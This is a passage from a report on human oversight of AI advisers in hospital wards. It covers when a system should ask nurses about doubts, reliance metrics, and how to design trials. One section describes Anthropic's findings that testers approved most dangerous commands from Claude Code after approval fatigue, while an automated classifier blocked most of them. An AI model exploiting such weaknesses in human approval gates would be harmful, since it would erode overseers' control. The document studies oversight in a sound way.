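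Part of the problem is alarm fatigue, which comes from the volume of alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The data were partly self-reported and came from a single point in time, so busier wards could explain some of the difference.

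AI agents that write and run software provide a cleaner test, because researchers can plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue". The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Plans may need more correction than single commands, but users were clearly willing to refuse some kinds of request. Most users (62%) had also turned off at least some requests, either by bypassing permissions or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

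Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

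An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught six of the 116 it let through, so also having a person approve every command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but the result is plausible because the danger was visible in the text of the command and the testers had no private information. In August 2026 the company made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers.

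Routine answers also make the record much less informative. In the earlier example of 1,000 low-risk patients, attentive nurses voiced doubts about 12 of the 20 who deteriorated and 98 of the 980 who stayed well. An answer of "no concerns" from them lowers a patient's risk from 2% to 0.9% (8 in 890). Now suppose that nurses answer "no concerns" by reflex to three-quarters of the questions. They would voice doubts about roughly three of the 20 and 25 of the 980. A stated doubt would still have a likelihood ratio of about 6, but "no concerns" would lower the risk only to 1.7% (17 in 972), so the hospital's 972 reassuring entries would contain almost no information.

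### A rule for asking

A question is worth asking when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm by more than the cost of the interruption:

pL − fM > c.

- p is the chance that the question brings out a correct doubt that changes the decision.
- L is the loss that this avoids.
- f is the chance that the question brings out a mistaken doubt that changes the decision.
- M is the loss that the mistaken change causes.
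- c is the cost of the interruption, including its effect on later answers.

A doubt counts towards p or f only if the operator would have kept it quiet unless asked and it changes the decision.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the adviser recommends sending a surgical patient home. The ward measures losses in units, and one unit is the loss from taking a nurse away from her work for a minute. A wrong discharge counts as 1,000 units and a needless extra night in hospital as 50. Asking the nurse a question counts as 2, one for her minute and one because she will pay less attention to later questions. The question has a 0.5% chance of stopping a wrong discharge and a 4% chance of delaying a right one.

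The second column is for a patient who lives beside the hospital with a watchful relative, so the loss from a wrong discharge would be only 600.

| | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit, pL | 5 | 3 |
| Expected harm, fM | 2 | 2 |
| Difference | 3 | 1 |
| Cost of interruption, c | 2 | 2 |
| Ask? | Yes | No |

Whether the question is worth asking depends on whether the loss is above or below 800. In both patients' cases, asking produces eight mistaken changes for every correct one, but it is still worthwhile for the patient who lives further away.

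The ward can also make the question worth asking in more cases by responding to doubts more mildly. If a doubt led to a second examination before discharge instead of an extra night, M might fall from 50 to 10. The expected harm would then be 0.4, and the question would be worth asking even for the patient next door, provided the examination caught the same errors.

The hardest figure to estimate is p, because it is so small. With the larger loss, asking is worthwhile if p is above 0.4%. A ward that asked 2,000 questions and saw ten correct changes would estimate p at 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24% to 0.92%. Because that range includes 0.4%, the ward could not tell whether the questions were worthwhile. The rule is therefore more useful for ranking kinds of cases than for deciding close ones.

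Asking questions often also changes these figures. Anthropic's testers were about 3.4 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command at the start as after 50 requests. If nurses' attention fell as much, p would drop from 0.5% to about 0.15%. Reflex answers would also produce fewer mistaken doubts. If f fell by the same factor, the difference between benefit and harm would drop from 3 to about 0.9, which is less than the cost of asking.

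### Signals that could trigger a question

A system can't observe p directly, but it can look for signs that p or L is unusually high.

| Trigger | Why ask then | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | The adviser is more likely to be wrong | Errors the model makes with confidence |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The patient differs from those in the training data | A patient with ordinary data and one missing fact |
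| Irreversible action | A mistake would be costly | Harm from routine steps, such as a long gap between checks |
| Signs of high trust | The operator may have stopped checking | Errors that a sceptical operator also overlooks |
| Random audit | It can reach any kind of case | Most individual errors, because it covers few cases |

Model uncertainty is the obvious first criterion, because errors are concentrated in the uncertain cases. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 with 60% confidence and 900 with 97% confidence. If those confidence levels are accurate, about 40 of the uncertain recommendations and 27 of the confident ones are wrong. Asking about only the 100 uncertain cases covers most of the errors with a tenth of the questions needed to ask about every case.

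But the remaining 27 errors may be the ones an operator is best able to catch. An adviser is often uncertain because the recorded facts conflict, and the nurse may find them just as confusing. In a broken-leg case, the recorded facts look fine, so the adviser is confident. The man who stopped his steroids has normal observations and a green score, so a system that asked only when it was uncertain would never ask about him. Better calibration (making stated confidence match actual accuracy) would not solve this. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong in 3% of the cases it rates at 97%, and its confidence scores don't distinguish those cases from the rest.

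A check for unfamiliar inputs would miss him too. It would flag a patient with a rare combination of blood results, but his data resemble those of hundreds of other people after bowel surgery. The next two triggers don't depend on the model's assessment of the patient. An irreversible action such as discharge raises L whatever the score is, and it should prompt a question even if nobody yet has a doubt that would justify a hold. A trigger based on trust depends on the operator's state of mind, which a system may be unable to detect.

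Random audits are the only way to learn what the other triggers miss. The system asks about a small random share of all cases, including confident and routine ones, and marks those answers so analysts can separate them from the rest. The results build up slowly. If a ward has 1,000 low-risk ratings a month and audits 5% of them, it will ask about 50 patients, one of whom will deteriorate. Ten wards pooling their audits would see ten such patients a month, enough to start comparing kinds of cases within a year or two.

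### Adapting to the operator's trust

The best evidence for trust as a trigger comes from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). Laypeople answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each condition. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned who had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

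Both high and low trust predicted mistakes. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then varied the AI's help according to trust. When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation giving one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. The researchers measured inappropriate reliance as the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates.

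| Help | Fall in inappropriate reliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation at low trust | 9% to 38% | 10% to 19% |
| Counter-explanation at high trust | 19% to 36% | 8% to 20% |

The best figures, 38% and 20%, come from different kinds of help. Both apply only when the person and the AI had initially disagreed and trust was very low or very high. Across all disagreements, the gains from counter-explanations were smaller.

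Timing mattered as well as content. When the AI was overconfident and showed a counter-explanation every time, people with high trust did worse than those who never saw one. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counter-explanations less closely when one always appears.

Pauses were tested only with laypeople. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. For people with low trust, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. The pause that worked came after the recommendation and only when trust was high, unlike the fixed forcing designs described earlier.

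A ward would struggle to copy this. Participants reported their trust after every problem, and doing the same on a ward would constantly interrupt staff. The researchers tried to infer trust from the record of right and wrong answers instead, but no method had an F-measure above 0.5 out of 1 for detecting either high or low trust. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas a nurse may wait hours or never find out. High trust is also not a problem when an operator's adviser is nearly always right.

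The experiment tested explanations and pauses. It did not test whether asking operators what they know would bring out more doubts when trust is high.

### Systems that learn when to help

A designer can let a system learn triggers from experience instead of choosing them by hand. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, from a project led by Zana Buçinca, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the best results. The task was to pick the better of two exercise programmes for a fictitious person. The system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request.

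The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help and recorded how well they did. The system used these records to learn a policy for which kind of help to give in each of 64 situations, defined by the topic, the person's knowledge and need for cognition, and the state of the AI. The researchers then tested the policy with 316 people and again with 964. In the larger experiment, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time with the policy and 67% when they always saw a recommendation. People high in need for cognition were right 75% and 69% of the time, respectively. The AI alone was right 73% of the time.

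These gains are probably far above what a real system could achieve. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, says one of the system's inputs is the AI model's confidence, but in the experiments that input was whether the AI was right. The policy could therefore withhold help exactly when the help was wrong. A real adviser with that knowledge would not need a person, because in a choice between two options it could switch to the other one whenever it was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the simplification is unrealistic.

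They found that people high in need for cognition were more than twice as likely to request optional help as people low in it. An optional box for doubts may likewise attract operators who were already thinking hard and miss the others.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that keeps learning which form of support suits each person. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this assumes people will keep reacting to a form of support the same way, even though each experience with it changes their trust. Alarm fatigue is a reason to take the objection seriously, since a question that worked in the first week may not work in the tenth.

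### Spending a limited number of questions

If nurses can give only a few considered answers per shift, the ward has to ration them. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, worked out how to do this for a related problem: when to show a person extra information, such as a model's prediction, if the system can do so only for a fixed share of cases. For each kind of case, they define the value of the information as

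expected loss without it − expected loss with it.

They prove that the best policy is to show the information first in the cases where this value is highest, and to stop when the budget runs out or the value is no longer positive. By the same logic, a ward should rank its cases by pL − fM and ask about those at the top.

Learning these values from records requires examples of each kind of case both with and without the information. For questions to nurses, random audits would supply the cases with the information. The method assumes that each decision depends only on what the person saw for that case. Alarm fatigue breaks this assumption because earlier questions affect later answers. The ward should therefore estimate the values while asking questions at about the rate it plans to use. Giacchetta and colleagues show that a policy built on poor estimates can do worse than never showing the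 information.

In their two user studies, the learned policy did at least as well as letting people choose when to see a prediction. It might have done better if people had followed the predictions more closely, but they seemed less inclined to follow a prediction that appeared automatically than one they had requested. Nurses may similarly give less thought to a question that interrupts them than to a doubt they choose to record, so the form should always be open to them.

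Some evidence suggests that an AI keeps people's attention better when it speaks up less often. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that skipped some at random and told people it was selective. The advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves experts were more likely to accept advice from the selective AI, and their acceptance declined less over repeated decisions, apparently because weighing less advice took less effort. People who rated their expertise low tended to accept less. The experiment tested advice rather than questions, so it only suggests that experienced nurses would answer more carefully if the system asked less often.

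For the surgical ward, the shift-start rating recommended earlier is a reasonable exception to asking selectively. Rating 12 patients in one sitting disrupts work much less than 12 separate interruptions, and the nurse is already thinking about each patient at that point. After that, the system might ask at most three more questions per shift. It should ask first about irreversible steps such as discharge, then about patients whose data are unfamiliar or whose score is close to the threshold for action. About one question in ten should be about a patient chosen at random. If nurses start to answer in a second or two, or "no concerns" stops predicting which patients stay well, the ward should cut the number of questions before it tries new wording.

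## Test whether the questions improve outcomes or add noise

Asking about doubts can cause mistakes as well as prevent them, so a hospital has to measure both. For each case, it needs to know what the operator thought before seeing the advice, what the adviser recommended, and what the final decision was.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts cases into eight reliance patterns by whether each of the three was right or wrong.

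| Operator at first | Adviser | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The decision kept an answer both had right |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The operator abandoned an answer both had right |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Corrective override |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice misled the operator |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the operator |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Mistaken override |
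| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The operator rescued an answer both had wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Nobody caught the error |

Questions matter most when the operator and the adviser disagree, but they can also change decisions the two initially agreed on. The nurse might agree with the score that the man is low-risk until a question reminds her that he has stopped taking his steroids. A question might also make her doubt a correct rating that she had agreed with.

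### When the two together beat either alone

For a yes-or-no decision, the number of right answers that the operator adds to the adviser's is

(corrective overrides + rescued answers) − (mistaken overrides + abandoned answers).

If the final decision always matches the answer when the operator and adviser agree, no answers are rescued or abandoned. The operator's corrective overrides must then outnumber the mistaken ones, or the hospital would do at least as well by always following the adviser. When the adviser is more accurate than the operator, passing this test is enough for synergy, because decisions that beat the adviser also beat the operator. When the operator is more accurate, the harder test is whether advice corrects the operator more often than it misleads them.

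Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a real or simulated AI's answer, and then made a final decision.

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 76% right | 77% right |
| Adviser alone | 80% right | 73% right |
| Final decisions | 77% right | 80% right |
| Corrective overrides | 202 | 954 |
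| Mistaken overrides | 238 | 251 |
| Advice corrected the operator | 46 | 827 |
| Advice misled the operator | 21 | 540 |

The radiologists reading knee MRIs failed the test, with 202 corrective overrides and 238 mistaken ones. That difference could be due to chance, but they also abandoned 11 right answers that they shared with the AI and corrected only one wrong shared answer. The endoscopists passed easily, with 954 corrective overrides and 251 mistaken ones. They were more accurate than their AI, so they also had to pass the harder test, which they did by 827 to 540.

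Synergy appeared in three of the seven datasets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who overrode it mistakenly more often than they corrected it. Clinicians there who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice about 85% to 91% of the time, but those who were wrong at first also kept their answer against right advice 59% to 84% of the time. This suggests that the problem was resistance to good advice, rather than what Campagner and colleagues call a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. A question that encouraged more doubt about the AI's advice would probably have made these clinicians' decisions worse.

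The seven studies show what a question about doubts would have to achieve, but none of them tested one.

### Why less over-reliance is not enough

In an invented set of 1,000 cases where the operator and the adviser disagree, the operator is right in 300 and the adviser in 700. The total of correct decisions is the number of cases where operators are right and keep their own answer, plus the number where they are wrong and accept the adviser's.

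| | Hold out when right (of 300) | Hold out when wrong (of 700) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 100 | 140 | 660 |
| A question that raises all holding out by 20 points | 160 | 280 | 580 |
| A question that helps operators discriminate | 160 | 150 | 710 |

Following the adviser every time would give 700 correct decisions, so involving operators is worthwhile only with the question that helps them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. But both questions reduce over-reliance equally, from 67% to 47% of the cases in which the adviser is wrong, so a hospital that measured only over-reliance would count both as successes.

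Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates the two effects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Let H be the share of wrong advice against which operators hold out, and F the share of right advice against which they hold out. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

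The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. What the theory calls sensitivity, d′, measures how well operators tell wrong advice from right advice, and is different from the sensitivity of a nurse's worry. The response bias, c, measures how reluctant operators are to object, whether the advice is right or wrong.

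Without a question, d′ in the example is 0.41 and c is 0.64. The question that makes operators hold out more often, whether or not they should, lowers c to 0.08. It also lowers d′ slightly, to 0.34, so operators are no better at choosing when to hold out. The question that helps them tell when to hold out raises d′ to 0.88.

Real operators may start from a similar level. In the ten datasets Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with an AI kept their answer 80% of the time when they were right and 66% when they were wrong, giving a d′ of about 0.43. Explanations from the AI had no consistent effect on d′ or bias.

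These totals treat both kinds of error as equally bad, which is rarely true on a ward. The question that raises all holding out prevents 60 wrong acceptances and causes 140 mistaken overrides. It would therefore be worthwhile if a wrong acceptance were more than 2.3 times as bad as a mistaken override. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for setting the threshold. In simplified form, an operator should object when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds

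(odds that the advice is right) × (cost of a mistaken override ÷ cost of a wrong acceptance).

With odds of 7 to 3, the threshold is 2.3 if a missed deterioration and a needless check are equally bad. If a missed deterioration is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.12, and almost any doubt justifies a check. But a ward that only wants more checks can lower the score at which the system orders one, instead of questioning its nurses. That interrupts staff only when there is a check to do.

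### Interfaces that change how often people follow advice

Interface changes often affect how much people follow advice without helping them judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. This raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%.

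Accuracy rose by about two points, which was not a significant change, and it rose only because the AI was usually right. With an adviser this accurate, a doubt prompt could lower accuracy by making people slightly more likely to reject advice, whether right or wrong, even though they would catch more errors. For this reason, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers should report reliance and accuracy separately, since either alone can mislead.

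Accuracy can also stay the same while the kind of error changes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of words contained a given theme. Those who received an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was there than those without AI, although accuracy did not differ significantly. Those given tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation needed about as much evidence as those without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling whether the theme was present, but it did not stop a recommendation from reducing the amount of evidence they needed to say it was.

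An older experiment compared three ways to improve reliance directly. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, and answered again. Some saw the advice unchanged. For the others, the researchers made one of three changes:

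- They added a disclaimer that told people to verify the information.
- They highlighted the words about which the model was uncertain.
- They removed the stated answer, so that people had to work it out from the reasoning.

The results for the logic questions cover only cases in which the participant and the advice had disagreed.

| | Followed advice that would help | Kept own answer when advice would not help |
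|---|---|---|
| Unchanged advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Answer removed | 58% | 63% |

Only the disclaimer improved both figures. Its effect on the combined measure was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the experiment involved many comparisons, and the disclaimer did not similarly improve the bean estimates. Highlighting and removing the answer mostly made people follow less advice of either kind, although the declines in following helpful advice were not statistically significant on the logic questions.

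The researchers had also made half of the logic advice wrong, which favours any change that makes people more sceptical. At the rates in the table, highlighting would improve people's choices only if following the advice would help in fewer than 56% of disagreements. In the invented example, the adviser is right in 70% of disagreements, so highlighting would do more harm than good.

Opinions were a poor guide to these effects. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly relied on or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice, so a hospital should not judge a prompt by how confident its nurses feel.

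The broader research is no more encouraging. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it made reliance worse, and six reported no clear effect. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so the improvements may not hold for experienced nurses.

### Whether gains carry over to new cases

A prompt might also help on the cases tested in an experiment but fail on others. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, examined this problem by reanalysing a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. In that experiment, 1,621 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions, either alone or with an AI's answer and explanation. On the questions used, people with AI advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

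Riedl and Weidmann then treated those questions as a random sample of all the questions the experiment could have used, to allow for the chance that the original set happened to suit the combination. The advantage carried over to new cases for both kinds of review, but not for the LSAT questions.

The gains came almost entirely from following the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement they would have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. People differed nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in how good their judgment was, so a group that looks skilled with one adviser may look poor with another that makes more errors.

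Two-way conversation did better in a second dataset, in which 667 people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning alone and then in a chat with one of two older models. They improved by 16 percentage points with the weaker model and 24 with the stronger. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, and with the stronger model they beat the AI's own score of 71%. (Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" more loosely, for any gain from the joint process.) This gives some hope for systems that exchange information with their operators. But the participants questioned the AI, which did not ask what they knew, so the experiment did not test the kind of prompt the ward is considering.

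### Five conditions to compare

A hospital could check only that the question appears, that staff have been trained and that the override button works. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) write that regulators face a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real operators, which take a lot of resources. Because the question will interrupt nurses for years, it is worth running an experiment, with five conditions.

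| Condition | What happens | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | Researchers score the system's recommendations as if everyone had followed them | Whether operators add anything |
| Operator alone | Nurses decide without seeing the recommendation | Whether the adviser adds anything |
| Both, no prompt | Nurses see the recommendation and decide | How well the present system works |
| Both, equal delay | The screen waits for as long as an answer usually takes, but asks nothing | Whether a pause is enough |
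| Both, with the question | The system asks about doubts | Whether the question does more than a pause |

Researchers often leave out an equal delay as a comparison. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a ten-second pause with no question reduced over-reliance in people with high trust. If the ward compared its question only with the present system, it could mistake the effect of a pause for the effect of the wording. The CONCERN trial had a similar gap because it had no comparison display. The delay and the question should come at the same point in the decision.

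To measure all eight reliance patterns, researchers have to ask nurses for their judgment before they see the score, and asking is itself a form of cognitive forcing. In the groups without a question, researchers should therefore record only whether nurses accepted or overrode the advice and whether the advice was right. Results from the group without the adviser can show how often nurses judge the same cases correctly.

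### Planted errors in simulated patients

The first stage should use simulated patients, because nobody can safely plant wrong ratings among real ones. The operators should be nurses from similar wards. Each simulation has to give them information the model lacks, such as a video of a man who answers in single words or an actor who mentions the steroid tablets. Otherwise the simulation will test only whether the question makes nurses reread the chart.

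Errors should be about as common as they are in practice. If half of the ratings are wrong, nurses will soon look for mistakes in a way they wouldn't on a ward. If 2% of low-risk ratings are wrong, a nurse who assesses 50 simulated patients should see one error. At half a minute per patient, this takes 25 minutes.

Suppose nurses without a question catch 30% of the planted errors, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. The usual formula for the number of errors needed in each group is

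n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. Here it gives

7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) ÷ 0.04 = 90.

With one error per nurse, that means about 90 nurses in each of the four groups that need them, or 360 in all. Each group would also assess about 4,400 correctly rated patients, enough to measure mistaken overrides quite precisely.

The 90 errors should vary. A question might work well for stopped steroids because its wording happens to bring medicines to mind, but do nothing for a change in colour. The researchers should write several dozen different errors, assign them to nurses at random, and treat them in the analysis as a sample of the errors that could occur.

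If the question does no better than the delay in these conditions, the hospital has little reason to try it on real patients. A null result from a much smaller simulation would not justify deciding against a trial with patients.

### A trial on real wards

If a question passes the simulation, the second stage should test whether it helps patients. Researchers should randomly assign whole units to receive no prompt, the question, or a delay as long as the one the question causes. This is harder than assigning individual patients, but a nurse who is asked about one patient may start asking herself the same question about the next, even if that patient is in a different group. The groups should be balanced for type of unit and past rates of deterioration.

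In the units without the question, the system should also log each time it would have asked. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* used a similar method to test alerts about drugs that can harm injured kidneys. When a patient in the control group met the criteria, the software recorded an alert that no clinician could see. The researchers could then compare patients across groups who had met the same criteria.

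The main outcome could be late recognition, meaning that a patient deteriorated and nobody responded within a set time. Reviewers who don't know which group the patient was in should judge this from the records, including whether a patient who recovered had needed the treatment. Deaths and cardiac arrests matter too. Transfers to intensive care are harder to interpret, because a transfer may be a sign of harm or the right response to a doubt.

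Researchers should also record each step between the question and the outcome: whether the nurse voiced a doubt, whether someone came, and whether treatment changed. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* describes an earlier trial by Wilson and colleagues in which 1,201 patients received care with automatic alerts about kidney injury and 1,192 received standard care. The alerts reduced neither deaths nor dialysis. Doctors had not changed how they managed the condition, so there was little reason to expect better results.

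Late recognition is rare among low-risk patients, so the trial has to be very large. Suppose it happens to 15 in 1,000 such patients without the question, and the hospital hopes to cut this to 12. The same formula gives about 23,200 patients in each group.

Randomising by unit increases that number, because patients on the same unit share staff and habits. The multiplier is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between units. With 600 patients per unit and a ρ of just 0.001, the multiplier is 1.6. Each group then needs about 37,100 patients from 62 units, and three groups need about 111,000. The CONCERN trial had about 61,000 hospital stays.

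Few hospitals could do this alone. They can join a larger trial, or choose a more common outcome, such as the time until someone rechecks a deteriorating patient. They can also leave out the delay on real wards if it made no difference in the simulation. An unclear result from a small trial on deaths would not show that the question is harmless. Poor planning is common in this field. Only seven of 13 randomised trials in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported calculating the sample size they needed.

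Much of the work of running a trial can happen inside the electronic record. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a feasibility trial at University College Hospital in London in which the record system and ordinary staff handled screening, consent, randomisation and outcomes without a dedicated research team.

Automation can also fail unnoticed. *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing* reports that a programming error disrupted notifications during the last seven months of a trial, so the trial had too few notifications to meet its original plan. Many of the prescribers were also receiving alerts from a second trial. Someone should check weekly that the questions are appearing, and the hospital should delay other new prompts on the same units.

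### Time costs and wear

The questions take up nursing time through the rechecks they prompt as well as the answers. Suppose each of 1,000 questions takes 20 seconds to answer, nurses voice 110 doubts, and each doubt leads to a ten-minute recheck. The answers take about 5.6 hours and the rechecks about 18.3. If the questions prevent three late recognitions, that is about eight hours of nursing time for each one prevented. That may be a good use of the time, but the hospital should also check whether other patients waited longer for pain relief or missed their observations.

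A trial of a few weeks will measure the question's effect only while it is new. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests than at the start, and the thresholds in Benk and Miller's experiment shifted within 20 puzzles. The ward trial should run for at least six months and compare H, F and d′ from month to month. Nurses have become worse at telling wrong ratings from right ones if d′ falls while c stays the same, and more reluctant to object if c rises while d′ stays the same.

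Small numbers make these measures unstable. A unit that catches all four errors in a month has an H of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding 0.5 to the count of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The count of false alarms needs the same correction.

After six months, the researchers can switch the question off in a random half of the units that had it. If nurses in those units start to miss more errors, the question was still helping. If nothing changes for several months, either the question had stopped helping or nurses had learned to look for missing facts by themselves. Either way, the ward no longer needs to ask it every day.

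### When to stop or remove the question

Before the trial, the hospital should write down what would end it. An independent committee should check for serious harm at fixed times and require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare success. Each check adds another chance of mistaking luck for a real effect. If the committee checks five times and acts on any p-value below 5%, a question with no effect has about a 14% chance of seeming to have one. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold at each check.

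Individual units also need a way to suspend the question at once, for example if a fault makes it appear during an emergency or hides the adviser's alarm. Once the trial ends, the decision should follow from rules like these:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Nurses catch more errors with the question than with the delay, and the benefit outweighs the added mistaken overrides and time | Keep the question |
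| The question and the delay do about equally well, and both beat no prompt | Use the delay |
| Nurses object more often to right and wrong ratings alike | Remove the question, and lower the score that triggers a check if more checks are worthwhile |
| Nurses voice more correct doubts but patients do no better | Fix the response to doubts, then test again |
| The benefit fades after some months | Ask less often, and remove the question if the benefit does not return |

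The hospital needs to decide in advance how small a difference counts as "about equally well", because a difference could be important even if it isn't statistically significant in a small trial.

Even a successful question should have an expiry date, perhaps a year after the trial. Before renewing it, the hospital should repeat the simulation with the current model and a new set of errors, because an update may have given the adviser the facts that nurses used to supply. If the hospital removes the question, it should leave the box for voluntary doubts on the screen and keep responding to what nurses write there.
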